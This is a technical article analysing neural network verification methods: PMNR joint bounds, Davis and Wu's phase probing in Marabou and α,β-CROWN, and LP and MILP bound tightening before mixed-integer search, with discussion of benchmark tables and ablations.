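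| LeakyReLU 5×100 | 100 | 97 (129 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |
| LeakyReLU 8×100 | 100 | 33 (501 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 |
| LeakyReLU 14×28 | 36 | 26 (16 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 |
| ReluSignMax | 36 | 18 (6,742 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | 0 |
| ReluBilinearSoftmax | 36 | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |
| LeakyReluSigmoid | 36 | 18 (19 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) |
| Total | 344 | 202 (751 s) | 301 (619 s) | 94 (4,622 s) |

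PMNR solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly, 65 of them on the 8×100 network. The 5×100 network has the same kind of activation and layer width, but default Marabou already solved nearly all of its queries. The gain was also large on ReluBilinearSoftmax, which multiplies neurons together and applies a softmax. This shows that joint bounds can help on networks that aren't piecewise linear. On ReluSignMax, PMNR solved no additional queries.

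Shmuel and Katz report that PMNR was 17% faster on average, but this figure depends mainly on ReluSignMax, whose 18 solved queries took 80% of DeepPoly's total time. Without that network, solved queries took an average of 268 seconds with PMNR and 164 with DeepPoly. If each unsolved query is counted as the full 14,100 seconds, the averages over all six networks are about 2,300 seconds for PMNR and 6,300 for DeepPoly. PMNR's advantage therefore comes from the queries that default Marabou couldn't finish.

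PMNR-ALL solved fewer than half as many queries as DeepPoly, probably because its initial pass often used most or all of the time limit. It solved none on the 14×28 network, where default Marabou solved most queries quickly. But its additional bounds evidently helped on ReluBilinearSoftmax, where it was the only configuration to solve all 36 queries, seven more than PMNR. It took nearly two hours per query there.

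Joint bounds for many neurons may still be practical despite the poor result for PMNR-ALL. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, PRIMA processed about 1,500 groups per query on an MNIST network with six layers of 200 neurons and took 69 seconds on average. Those runs used a 12-core machine and a different kind of network, but the difference in speed suggests that much of PMNR-ALL's running time comes from how it computes each bound. Shmuel and Katz list a comparison with PRIMA as future work.

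The paper doesn't report the number of search nodes or unstable neurons, and it combines SAT and UNSAT results. Readers therefore can't tell how often PMNR proved a property before the search began, or how much it reduced the search tree on the remaining queries.

### Why easy queries become slower

PMNR's root pass is slow, so it can take longer than the search it is meant to shorten. On the 5×100 network, each round takes about 2,000 LPs, because PMNR finds the minimum and maximum of each of the 500 hidden neurons in both a forward and a backward pass.

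Default Marabou was faster on the easier queries for every network except LeakyReluSigmoid. That network is the smallest of the six, with 280 hidden neurons, so its initial pass was probably short.

Additional rounds make the problem worse. Shmuel and Katz compared their limit of ten rounds with a single round. Both versions solved all 100 queries on the 5×100 network, so their average times are directly comparable. The average was 49 seconds with one round and 67 with up to ten, so the later rounds added 18 seconds per query on average.

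On the 14×28 network, one round solved 27 queries in 137 seconds on average, and ten rounds solved 29 in 1,321 seconds. The two additional queries can explain only part of the increase. Even if each took the full 14,100 seconds, the other 27 would still have averaged about 374 seconds with ten rounds, assuming that both versions solved them. So PMNR's high average on this network reflects both a slowdown and a few slow queries that DeepPoly left unsolved.

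### Which parts of PMNR produce the gain

One further ablation tested the choice of neurons by selecting a random layer and random unstable neurons within it. Another tested the joint bounds by making the initial pass with forward-backward analysis, which bounds hidden neurons on the assumption that the output is unsafe. The table combines these results with those for one and ten rounds.

| Network | Forward-backward analysis | PMNR, random neurons | PMNR, one round | PMNR, ten rounds |
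|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU 5×100 | 97 (137 s) | 100 (68 s) | 100 (49 s) | 100 (67 s) |
| LeakyReLU 8×100 | 33 (530 s) | 98 (305 s) | 97 (234 s) | 98 (294 s) |
| LeakyReLU 14×28 | 27 (54 s) | 29 (1,147 s) | 27 (137 s) | 29 (1,321 s) |
| ReluSignMax | 9 (2 s) | 9 (34 s) | 18 (5,607 s) | 18 (6,138 s) |
| ReluBilinearSoftmax | 10 (38 s) | 10 (69 s) | 29 (57 s) | 29 (54 s) |
| LeakyReluSigmoid | 18 (5 s) | 27 (21 s) | 27 (28 s) | 27 (22 s) |
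| Total | 194 (168 s) | 273 (261 s) | 298 (451 s) | 301 (619 s) |

One round provided nearly all the benefit of ten. Marabou solved 96 more queries with one round than with DeepPoly, and 99 more with ten. The average time on solved queries was 451 seconds with one round and 619 with ten. If unsolved queries are counted at the full time limit, the averages for one and ten rounds differ by only about 1%. One round therefore seems the better default unless solving a few more hard queries matters more than slowing down many easy ones.

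Forward-backward analysis solved eight fewer queries than DeepPoly. It gained one on the 14×28 network and lost nine on ReluSignMax. The time limit may explain the loss better than the quality of the bounds does. Forward-backward analysis solved its nine ReluSignMax queries in 2 seconds on average. If DeepPoly also solved those nine quickly, the other nine it solved must have taken about 13,500 seconds each, and a 5% slowdown would have pushed a typical one past the time limit. A small change in the order of the search could cause such a slowdown.

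PMNR solved 28 more queries with the selection heuristic than with randomly chosen neurons, 19 on ReluBilinearSoftmax and nine on ReluSignMax. On ReluBilinearSoftmax, PMNR with random neurons solved only as many queries as DeepPoly, so the choice of neurons seems to matter a great deal there. The ReluSignMax difference is less convincing because those nine queries may again have been close to the time limit. On the other four networks, both ways of choosing neurons solved the same number of queries.

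The 8×100 result is therefore hard to attribute to well-chosen joint bounds. PMNR solved 98 queries with either selection method, while forward-backward analysis solved 33. PMNR uses at most three neurons per round, so it computes joint bounds for no more than 30 of the network's 800 hidden neurons. Joint bounds on so few neurons may not be enough to triple the number of solved queries, especially since changing how the neurons were selected did not change that number.

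Another part of PMNR may explain more of the gain. The forward pass in Wu and colleagues' forward-backward analysis is DeepPoly, but PMNR's final tightening also solves LPs that contain the relaxations of all earlier layers, and it optimises the slopes of the lower relaxation lines. Both changes can tighten bounds throughout the network without joint bounds on neurons. Shmuel and Katz didn't test PMNR with the same LPs and slopes but no joint bounds, which would show how much these changes contribute.

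## Testing both phases of every unstable ReLU in Marabou and α,β-CROWN

PMNR computes joint bounds for only two or three selected neurons at a time. The method that Davis and Wu published in July 2026 runs a quick test on every unstable ReLU. The test fixes the ReLU as inactive and recomputes the bounds of the other neurons, then does the same with the ReLU active. Davis and Wu built the method into both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, so its effect can be compared in two very different solvers.

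Mixed-integer solvers use the same technique, called probing, to simplify a problem before they search. They temporarily set a binary variable to 0, then to 1, and work out what follows from each value. According to *Enhancing Presolve in Mixed Integer Programming by Combining Probing and Dual Fixing* (2026), all state-of-the-art solvers include probing. *Clique Probing for Mixed-Integer Programs* (von Holly-Ponientzietz, Hoen and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which switching probing off slowed solving by 7% to 33% on problems that take more than 1,000 seconds.

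### What the solver learns from each test

In the small network from the earlier sections, a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), a2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the output is y = c1 + c2, where c1 = ReLU(a1 + a2) and c2 = ReLU(a1 − a2). Suppose outputs of 4.2 or more are unsafe, and the solver tests the ReLU that produces c2. If this ReLU is inactive, y equals a1 + a2, which DeepPoly bounds above by 3. This is below 4.2, so the ReLU must be active in any counterexample, and the solver never has to split on it. Forward-backward analysis fixed the same phase by solving LPs from the output backwards.

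A test that finds no contradiction may still fix the phases of other neurons. Suppose instead that outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe, and the solver assumes that the ReLU for a1 is inactive. The output can still reach 2, so there is no contradiction. But a1 is now 0, so a1 − a2 can't be positive and the ReLU for c2 must be inactive too. The solver records this implication, which also means that if the ReLU for c2 is active, so is the one for a1.

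Each implication rules out one of the four phase combinations of two neurons, and so a quarter of all combinations for the whole network. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, used such implications in the verifier Venus, deriving them from formulas for pairs of neurons in the same layer or in consecutive layers. Davis and Wu's tests can find implications between neurons any number of layers apart, because each test recomputes bounds through the whole network.

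The third result is a tighter interval for neurons whose phase may remain undetermined. Every input puts the tested ReLU in one of its two phases, so any other neuron's value must lie in the interval computed for the inactive phase or the one computed for the active phase. The smallest interval containing both, called the interval union here, is therefore valid for every input.

The previous section used the expression z = a1 + 2·a2, whose true maximum is 4. Testing the ReLU for a1 gives:

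- **No assumption:** z ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2) + 2 = 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 3, which is at most 5.
- **Inactive:** a1 = 0, so z ≤ x1 − x2 + 2, which is at most 4.
- **Active:** a1 = x1 + x2, so z ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) + 2 = 2·x1 + 2, which is also at most 4.

The upper bound is 4 in both cases, so the union replaces [0, 5] with [0, 4]. A ReLU(z − 4.5) in the next layer would be unstable under the original interval but always inactive under the union. Even an LP with the full triangle relaxation of both neurons gives an upper bound of 5. The two DeepPoly passes give a tighter bound because fixing the phase makes the tested ReLU exactly linear, which removes the slack in its relaxation.

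The gain depends on which neuron the solver tests. If it tests the ReLU for a2 instead, the active case gives z ≤ 2.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 + 1, which can still reach 5, so the union is no tighter than the original interval. Testing every unstable neuron avoids guessing which ones will help, but a network with 200 of them needs 400 tests.

To reduce running time, Davis and Wu limit the computation in each test. Marabou runs one DeepPoly pass and a simplex feasibility check of at most 400 pivots. α,β-CROWN runs one pass of α-CROWN with relaxation slopes it has already optimised. On ACAS Xu, Marabou tested an average of 182 neurons per query in 5.4 seconds, or about 15 ms per phase tested.

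### Using the results during the search

The verifier passes the fixed phases and implications to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of true-or-false statements can all hold. At each node, the SAT solver combines these facts with the phases chosen by the splits so far. If they contradict one another, the verifier closes the node without computing any bounds. Otherwise, the SAT solver may derive further phases, which tighten the node's bounds.

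*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) introduced Planet, a verifier that also combined a SAT solver with phases derived from bounds. Planet looked for implied phases after each decision, whereas Davis and Wu collect many of the implications before the search begins.

Davis and Wu's baseline version of Marabou already learns facts from failed branches. In *PICID* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues adapted their earlier proof-shortening analysis to learn conflict clauses. When Marabou closes a node, PICID traces the proof back to the splits that the contradiction depended on. If only two of eight splits were responsible, the clause forbids only the combination of those two phases, which excludes a quarter of all phase combinations. A clause listing all eight splits would exclude one in 256. The baseline version of α,β-CROWN similarly learns cuts from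 closed branches using BICCOS, introduced in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025).

The new method shortens these clauses further. Suppose a clause forbids c2 active, a1 active and a2 inactive together. Since c2 can be active only if a1 is, the condition on a1 is redundant. Without it, the solver can apply the clause as soon as the other two phases are fixed. If the implications aren't enough to shorten a clause, the solver assumes its phases one at a time and recomputes the bounds after each. If the solver reaches a contradiction before assuming every phase, it drops the remaining ones from the clause.

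A shortened clause may contain only one phase, which fixes that neuron for the whole search. The solver may then repeat the tests, because the new fact can make others provable. It does this only when no splits are in force and the set of permanently fixed phases has grown. A full repeat takes about as much work as the first round, so repeating the tests at every node would take up most of the search time.

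### Results in Marabou

Davis and Wu compared Marabou with PICID alone to Marabou with PICID and the phase tests. They ran both on ACAS Xu, MNIST and SafeNLP, a set of text classifiers with 128 neurons each. Each query ran on four processor cores with a 20-minute limit. The last column gives the average time on solved UNSAT queries divided by their average number of states.

| Benchmark | Configuration | UNSAT | SAT | Timeouts | States (UNSAT) | Time (UNSAT) | Time per state |
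|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | PICID | 99 | 24 | 40 | 1,724 | 142.2 s | 82 ms |
| | With phase tests | 124 | 24 | 15 | 795 | 75.6 s | 95 ms |
| MNIST | PICID | 102 | 27 | 122 | 16.0 | 12.8 s | 800 ms |
| | With phase tests | 137 | 29 | 85 | 13.3 | 37.7 s | 2,800 ms |
| SafeNLP | PICID | 242 | 596 | 238 | 3,983 | 42.5 s | 11 ms |
| | With phase tests | 266 | 575 | 235 | 2,309 | 25.9 s | 11 ms |

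On ACAS Xu, the average number of states fell by 54% and the average time by 47%. The time per state rose from about 82 to 95 ms, and the tests could account for around half of that increase. But the two configurations solved different sets of queries, so the 25 additional queries may also have taken longer per state.

PICID's evaluation shows how misleading such averages can be. Its baseline was a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format but doesn't learn clauses. On ACAS Xu, the average time on solved UNSAT queries rose from 522 seconds without clause learning to 631 with it, because PICID solved additional hard queries. On the queries that every tool in the comparison solved, the average fell from 522 to 226 seconds.

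Davis and Wu don't give average times for the queries solved both with and without phase tests, but their totals provide a lower limit on the speedup. PICID alone spent about 14,100 seconds on its 99 solved ACAS Xu queries. With phase tests, Marabou spent about 9,400 seconds on 124. If these include the original 99, those 99 took at most 95 seconds on average, at least 33% less than before. The same calculation for SafeNLP also gives a reduction of at least 33%. The phase tests therefore probably made the solver faster on queries it could already solve in both benchmarks.

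MNIST is different because the search trees were already small. Going from 16 to 13 states at 800 ms each would save about 2 seconds, while the tests took a median of 38 seconds.

The MNIST tests took 135 seconds on average and 492 at most. Davis and Wu attribute the gap between the median and the mean to a few outliers. But if half the queries took at most 38 seconds, the slower half must have averaged at least 232 for the mean to reach 135, so long testing times were common.

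The tests took up 2.6% of total running time on ACAS Xu, 19.2% on MNIST and less than 0.1% on SafeNLP. These shares seem to include timeouts, since counting each timeout as 20 minutes roughly reproduces all three figures. Timeouts made up about 90% of the total time on MNIST, so the tests probably took up much more than 19.2% of the time on solved queries.

Mixed-integer solvers limit the time spent on such tests by ranking the variables and stopping when further tests bring too little progress. A verifier could do the same, or reuse the results on related queries. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) proved in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that a conflict clause remains valid if a later query on the same network has a smaller input range or a smaller set of unsafe outputs. Reusing clauses in Marabou made their sequences of related queries run up to 1.9 times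 as fast. Davis and Wu suggest reusing implications in the same way, which would spread the time spent on the tests over several queries, but they haven't tried this.

### The lost counterexamples on SafeNLP

The number of SAT answers on SafeNLP fell from 596 to 575. The tests took only a quarter of a second per query, so their running time can't explain the loss. Davis and Wu attribute it to chance changes in the order of the search.

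The baseline had already found far more counterexamples than it had missed, so chance could cause a net loss of SAT answers. For comparison, a parallel configuration with 16 cores found 632 counterexamples on nearly the same set of queries in the PICID evaluation.

The totals alone don't establish this explanation. The method gained 24 UNSAT answers and lost 21 SAT answers, while the number of timeouts hardly changed. The same totals could arise if some queries had switched from SAT to UNSAT, which would be an error. Davis and Wu prove that the method is sound, so any such error would have to come from the implementation or from rounding. A query-by-query comparison would show whether any answers switched, but the paper doesn't include one.

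### Smaller trees and modest time savings in α,β-CROWN

In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Wu and four other researchers left phase fixing out of α,β-CROWN. They considered it unsound with α-CROWN because narrowing one ReLU's input interval can loosen later bounds. Davis and Wu's newer paper uses α-CROWN for its phase tests without discussing this objection.

The newer paper's reasoning seems correct. Looser bounds are still valid for the phase in which the solver computed them, so the union of the two intervals is also valid. If the union is wider than the original interval, the solver can keep the original. DeepPoly's bounds can also loosen in this way, yet *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* used phase fixing with DeepPoly in Marabou.

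Davis and Wu used large image classifiers for the α,β-CROWN experiment. An attack found every counterexample before the search began, so the phase tests could affect only UNSAT queries. The table gives the results without and with the tests.

| Network | UNSAT solved | Average states | Average time | Average testing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91 → 92 | 2,447 → 1,583 | 5.1 → 4.3 s | 0.2 s |
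| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 88 → 90 | 4,434 → 2,713 | 13.3 → 10.1 s | 0.3 s |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95 → 97 | 9,096 → 2,652 | 17.9 → 16.1 s | 4.1 s |
| TinyImageNet | 131 → 135 | 1,684 → 1,763 | 31.0 → 30.0 s | 2.9 s |

On CNN-B-Adv, the average number of states fell by 71%, but the average time fell by only 10%. Running the tests took up part of the time saved. α,β-CROWN also runs the attack and a first round of bound computation before any search, and a smaller tree doesn't shorten these steps. During the search, the GPU processes many nodes at once, so removing some probably doesn't reduce the time in proportion.

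The two additional queries may also make the speedup look smaller than it was. If each took almost the full limit of 350 seconds, the other 95 would have averaged about 9 seconds. If both were quick, the others would have averaged about 16 seconds. The reduction on the original queries could therefore be from 8% to nearly 50%, assuming the solver still solved all of them.

On TinyImageNet, the solver finished four more queries with the tests, and the total time on solved queries stayed almost the same. The average number of states rose by 5%, but the four additional queries could account for all of that if they needed about 4,400 states each, so the increase doesn't show that the tests enlarged any search tree.

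Both solvers proved more queries UNSAT on every benchmark, but the gains were much larger in Marabou. Marabou took 82 ms per state on ACAS Xu, so avoiding about 930 states could save over a minute. In α,β-CROWN, the same reduction would save less than 2 seconds on CNN-B-Adv, at about 2 ms per state, and about 17 seconds on TinyImageNet, at about 18 ms.

### Why component counts don't replace an ablation

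Davis and Wu counted how often three parts of the method produced something. The table gives the averages per query for Marabou. Its last column shows how many queries had clauses that the solver tried to shorten.

| Benchmark | Neurons tested | Bounds tightened per tested neuron | SAT-solver checks | Nodes closed by these checks | Queries with clauses to shorten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 182 | 4.02 | 729 | 8.0 | 27 of 147 |
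| MNIST | 353 | 2.90 | 854 | 6.7 | 16 of 160 |
| SafeNLP | 105 | 0.03 | 211 | 1.5 | 61 of 365 |

Interval unions tightened hundreds of bounds per query on ACAS Xu and MNIST, but only about three on SafeNLP. If all 128 SafeNLP neurons are in one hidden layer, fixing one neuron's phase can't tighten the other neurons' bounds in a forward pass, which would explain the low count. In α,β-CROWN, the unions produced 0.25 to 0.35 tightenings per tested neuron.

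These counts don't predict search reduction. On SafeNLP, the average number of states on solved UNSAT queries fell by 42% although the unions tightened almost no bounds, so most of the gain probably came from other parts of the method. On MNIST, the unions tightened about 1,000 bounds per query, but the average number of states on solved UNSAT queries barely changed.

One reason is that the counts don't measure the size of each effect. A bound that moves by 0.001 counts as much as one that fixes a neuron's phase. The SAT solver closed only eight nodes per query on ACAS Xu, but the effect of closing a node depends on its depth. Closing one near the root could save hundreds of states, while closing one near the bottom might save none. Marabou shortened 93% to 96% of the clauses it tried to shorten, but it had clauses to try on fewer than one in five queries. The counts also exclude phases that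 the tests fixed directly through contradictions.

The parts also affect one another. Interval unions can fix phases that the solver would otherwise derive from implications, and implications help the solver shorten clauses. Davis and Wu switched all the parts on together, so their main experiment measures only the combined effect.

### Experiments that switch phase fixing off

Two other experiments in Marabou come closer to isolating the effect of phase fixing, although neither covers the full method. In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020), Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues tested a forerunner called iterative propagation. For each unstable ReLU, it assumes the phase expected to give the easier subproblem and runs Marabou for up to 2 seconds. If Marabou proves that phase impossible, the procedure fixes the ReLU to the other phase. It repeats until it can't fix any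 more phases, but it doesn't collect implications or interval unions.

On 680 queries with a one-hour limit, iterative propagation raised UNSAT answers from 458 to 463 and lowered SAT answers from 101 to 99. When the solver also used a rule for choosing which phase to explore first, iterative propagation raised UNSAT answers from 461 to 465 and SAT answers from 105 to 109. The gains were small, and the effect on SAT answers depended on whether the solver used this rule.

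On ACAS Xu, iterative propagation solved no additional queries, and the total time on the 45 solved SAT queries rose from 4,884 to 8,419 seconds. On a separate set of 120 queries, the researchers varied the time allowed per ReLU. Longer limits fixed more neurons, but beyond 8 seconds the procedure no longer saved time overall.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* uses tests that require less computation. The method simulates splits on ten candidate neurons to choose the best one, but only in the top five levels of the search tree. As a by-product, it combines the bounds from the simulated branches and fixes any phases they determine. The ablation switches off this phase fixing but keeps the choice of splits.

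| Configuration | NAP solved | NAP time | NN4Sys solved | NN4Sys time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR without simulated splits | 30 | 29.0 s | 80 | 127.1 s |
| Simulated splits, no phase fixing | 47 | 3.3 s | 80 | 147.6 s |
| Simulated splits and phase fixing | 47 | 3.7 s | 80 | 114.9 s |

On NAP, whose properties restrict which neurons are active, the gain came from better splits, and phase fixing made no clear difference. On NN4Sys, a set of networks used in computer systems, simulating splits without phase fixing made the solver slower than plain BaBSR. Adding phase fixing cut the average time by 22% and made the solver faster than BaBSR. If the 80 solved queries were the same each time, this is the clearest evidence that phases fixed by probing can save more time than they take to find. But the solver had already simulated the splits to choose among them, so phase fixing added almost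 no work. Davis and Wu's tests have to save enough time to offset all of their bound computations.

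## Solving an LP or MILP for each neuron before a mixed-integer search

Davis and Wu keep each phase test short because a network can have hundreds of unstable neurons. Another family of verifiers spends much longer on each neuron, solving one optimisation problem for its smallest possible input and another for its largest. These verifiers then pass the whole query to a general-purpose MILP solver such as Gurobi, which runs the search. All the tightening happens at the root, so researchers can time it separately from the search it is meant to shorten.

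### The MILP encoding of a ReLU

A MILP represents an unstable ReLU exactly by adding a binary variable a for its phase. If the input x lies in [l, u] and y is the output, the constraints are

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

With a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to 0, and the second then requires x ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. With a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = x, and the first requires x ≥ 0, so the neuron is active. Fixing a is therefore the same as making a case split.

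Until the solver fixes a, it lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP into an LP. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, prove that this LP is equivalent to the triangle relaxation. For a given x, raising a loosens the third constraint and tightens the fourth, so y reaches its maximum where the two limits meet, at a = (x − l)/(u − l). This maximum is u(x − l)/(u − l), the triangle's upper line.

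Loose bounds weaken this LP. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the LP allows any output up to −l·u/(u − l). This limit is 0.5 for the interval [−1, 1] and 5 for [−10, 10]. With more slack in each neuron, the LP is less likely to exclude unsafe outputs, so the solver has to branch more.

The constants l and u are called big-M coefficients. Some early verifiers replaced both −l and u with a single number M, the larger of the two. For a neuron with the interval [−1, 9], this widens the interval to [−9, 9] and raises the largest output the LP allows at x = 0 from 0.9 to 4.5.

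If tightening proves that l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the solver replaces all four constraints with y = x or y = 0. This removes the binary variable and halves the number of phase combinations.

### Two optimisation problems per neuron

Optimisation-based bound tightening minimises and then maximises a neuron's input, subject to the permitted network inputs and the constraints of all earlier layers. It works through the network layer by layer, because the new bounds of one layer go into the encoding of the next. The problems within a layer are independent, so they can be solved in parallel.

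*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) distinguishes two main versions of this method. If the problems solved for each neuron keep their binary variables, they are MILPs and give the neuron's exact range. Relaxing the binary variables turns them into LPs, which are faster to solve but give looser bounds.

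For the expression z = a1 + 2·a2 from the earlier sections, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 6, the LP gives 5, and the MILP gives the true maximum of 4.

This method solves two problems per neuron, and the problems for later layers are larger because they contain more of the network. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method scales poorly to large and deep networks. According to Sosnin and Tsay, the time for full tightening grows exponentially with depth at fixed width. If each problem covers only one layer, the time grows linearly, but the bounds are looser.

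Sosnin and Tsay also point out that α-CROWN with fully converged slopes gives the same bounds as the LP version. A verifier with a GPU can therefore approximate the LP bounds without an LP solver. Tighter bounds require keeping some binary variables or using joint relaxations like those in PMNR.

Verifiers solve these problems in a forward pass from the input, before the search begins. By contrast, the LPs in Wu and colleagues' backward pass contain the negated output property, and VeriStable runs MILP checks during its search.

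### Progressive tightening in MIPVerify

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, reduced the number of LPs by trying interval arithmetic first. Their verifier, MIPVerify, treats each ReLU as follows:

1. Interval arithmetic computes an upper bound. If it is at most zero, the neuron is inactive and the procedure stops.
2. Interval arithmetic computes a lower bound. If it is at least zero, the neuron is active and the procedure stops.
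3. For a neuron that is still unstable, an LP computes a tighter upper bound, followed if necessary by another LP for the lower bound.

Like Kouvaros and colleagues' dynamic back-substitution, this progressive tightening saves work because stable neurons don't need precise bounds. MIPVerify also skips the LPs for the first layer, where interval arithmetic is already exact.

Tjeng and colleagues tested the procedure on a convolutional MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to be robust. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1. In the table, build time is the time spent computing bounds, and solve time is how long the MILP solver then took. Each row except the first removes one improvement.

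| Configuration | Build time (s) | Solve time (s) | Total (s) | Mean nodes | Median nodes | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MIPVerify | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.91 | 0 | 0 |
| No progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Bounds valid for every image | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 | 65 | 0.47% |
| One M for both sides | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 | 105 | 3.0% |

Progressive tightening cut the total time by 55% without changing the average number of search nodes. It produced an equally strong encoding with fewer LPs, so all the time saved came from a faster root pass.

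The third row is a better test of how much tighter bounds help. Here MIPVerify computed bounds that hold for every image and reused them, instead of computing new bounds for the small region around each image. This saved about 2 seconds of build time per image but added 56 seconds of solve time, because the search tree grew from 2 nodes to 650. The table omits the 3,593 seconds it took to compute the reusable bounds once, which adds only 0.36 seconds per image over the 10,000 images in the test set.

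Using one M for both sides increased the build time more than a thousandfold. The LPs that tighten later layers contain the encodings of earlier ones, so a weak encoding probably also made the tightening slower and less effective.

The ablation has no row with bounds from interval arithmetic alone, so it doesn't show how much search the LPs save. The network also needed very little search. MIPVerify solved more than 95% of the images without branching, and computing bounds took 98% of its total time. The search takes much longer on harder networks, as the results for other MNIST classifiers show.

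| Network and training method | ReLUs | Unstable | Mean nodes | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, LP-based robust training | 4,804 | 121 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 750 | 136 |
| Large convolutional, LP-based robust training | 48,064 | 312 | 8.2 | 46 |
| One hidden layer, semidefinite robust training | 500 | 298 | 4,641 | 312 |

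The first two networks have the same architecture, but the second has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and took 39 times as long. However, the number of unstable neurons doesn't fully predict the time. The last two networks have about 300 each, but the small one needed hundreds of times as many search nodes. One reason may be that, before the search, bounds on the outputs ruled out nearly seven of the nine wrong digits for the large network and none for the small one.

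### How much LP bounds save over interval arithmetic

Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, ran the comparison missing from the MIPVerify ablation, although on a different task. They trained 1,080 networks to approximate mathematical functions of two variables, then ran Gurobi for up to 300 seconds on each network to find its minimum output. The networks had one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons, and some used a ReLU with a cap on its output.

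LP tightening reduced the average interval width by 46% compared with interval arithmetic and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. Gurobi's solving time fell by 43% on problems it solved with both sets of bounds, but the number of solved problems rose only from 911 to 912. The reported times seem to exclude the time spent solving the LPs, in which case the net saving was smaller.

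Another experiment by Plate and colleagues shows why interval width can be a misleading measure. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the network's function. They chose these numbers to make the weights small. On networks with ordinary ReLUs, this reduced the average interval width by 61%, more than LP tightening did across the whole set, but it stabilised no neurons and cut the time by only 6%.

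The small gain makes sense because rescaling doesn't remove any slack. Suppose a neuron has the interval [−4, 4] and an outgoing weight of 1. Halving its incoming weights and bias gives the interval [−2, 2] and an outgoing weight of 2. The largest error, at x = 0, falls from 2 to 1, but the outgoing weight doubles it, so the next layer still receives an error of 2. Any speed-up must come from other effects, such as better numerical behaviour in the solver.

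Changes to training had a much larger effect than tightening. With a moderate L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, Gurobi solved 352 of 360 problems instead of 151. It took 89% less time on the problems it solved both with and without the penalty. Stronger penalties sped up the solver further but eventually made the networks less accurate.

Pruning, which sets small weights to zero after training, works in a similar way. Lastruccio and colleagues prove that it cannot widen the intervals from interval arithmetic if the other weights stay fixed. A neuron's interval width is the sum of its input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of a weight, so removing a weight removes a non-negative term from the sum. In their experiments with more than 1,000 networks, pruning made optimisation 10 to 10,000 times as fast. They attribute this to a combination of tighter bounds, smaller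 problems and fewer binary variables.

A verifier can't use pruning as a tightening procedure because pruning changes the function the network computes. A proof about the pruned network holds for the original only with a separate bound on the difference between them.

### Whether exact bounds justify their cost

Plate and colleagues didn't test MILP tightening because earlier studies had found that the MILPs quickly take more time than they save. One of those studies is Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*. It compares three kinds of bounds:

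- *strong* bounds from a MILP for each neuron's minimum and another for its maximum
- *weak* bounds from the corresponding LPs
- *naive* bounds from a formula that gives every neuron in a layer the same limit

The naive bounds are even looser than those from ordinary interval arithmetic. The formula multiplies the largest upper bound in the previous layer by the largest sum of absolute weights of any neuron, then adds the largest bias.

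The researchers trained 96 MNIST classifiers, covering four combinations of width and depth, L1 and L2 penalties at three strengths each, and four thresholds for pruning small weights. They limited each MILP or LP to one hour.

Weak bounds were usually close to strong ones. In the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, a weak bound in the last layer was twice as large as the strong one. The gap grew exponentially from layer to layer, as errors in early layers carried over to later ones.

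LPs were also much faster, especially on deeper networks with L1 penalties and shallower networks with L2 penalties. More pruning and stronger penalties reduced the time needed for strong bounds more than for weak ones. MILP tightening is therefore most practical on networks that training or pruning has simplified.

Badilla and colleagues then used each set of bounds in a final MILP to search for the perturbation most likely to change a digit's classification. They ran ten of these problems per architecture, with pixel changes of up to 0.18 and another one-hour limit. They solved the most problems to optimality with strong bounds, followed by weak and then naive bounds. But weak bounds did better overall in the number of problems that came within 1% of the optimum.

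| Network shape | Result with each kind of bound |
|---|---|
| Shallower networks | All three came within 1% of the optimum, and naive bounds worked well |
| Two layers of 800 neurons | Weak bounds did better than strong bounds |
| Deepest networks | Strong bounds did best |

Strong bounds can't make the LP relaxation weaker, so the result for two wide layers probably reflects chance differences in Gurobi's search. With only ten problems per architecture, a few such differences could change the ranking. Finding the perturbation that changes the scores most is also harder than verification, which only requires determining whether any perturbation changes the classification.

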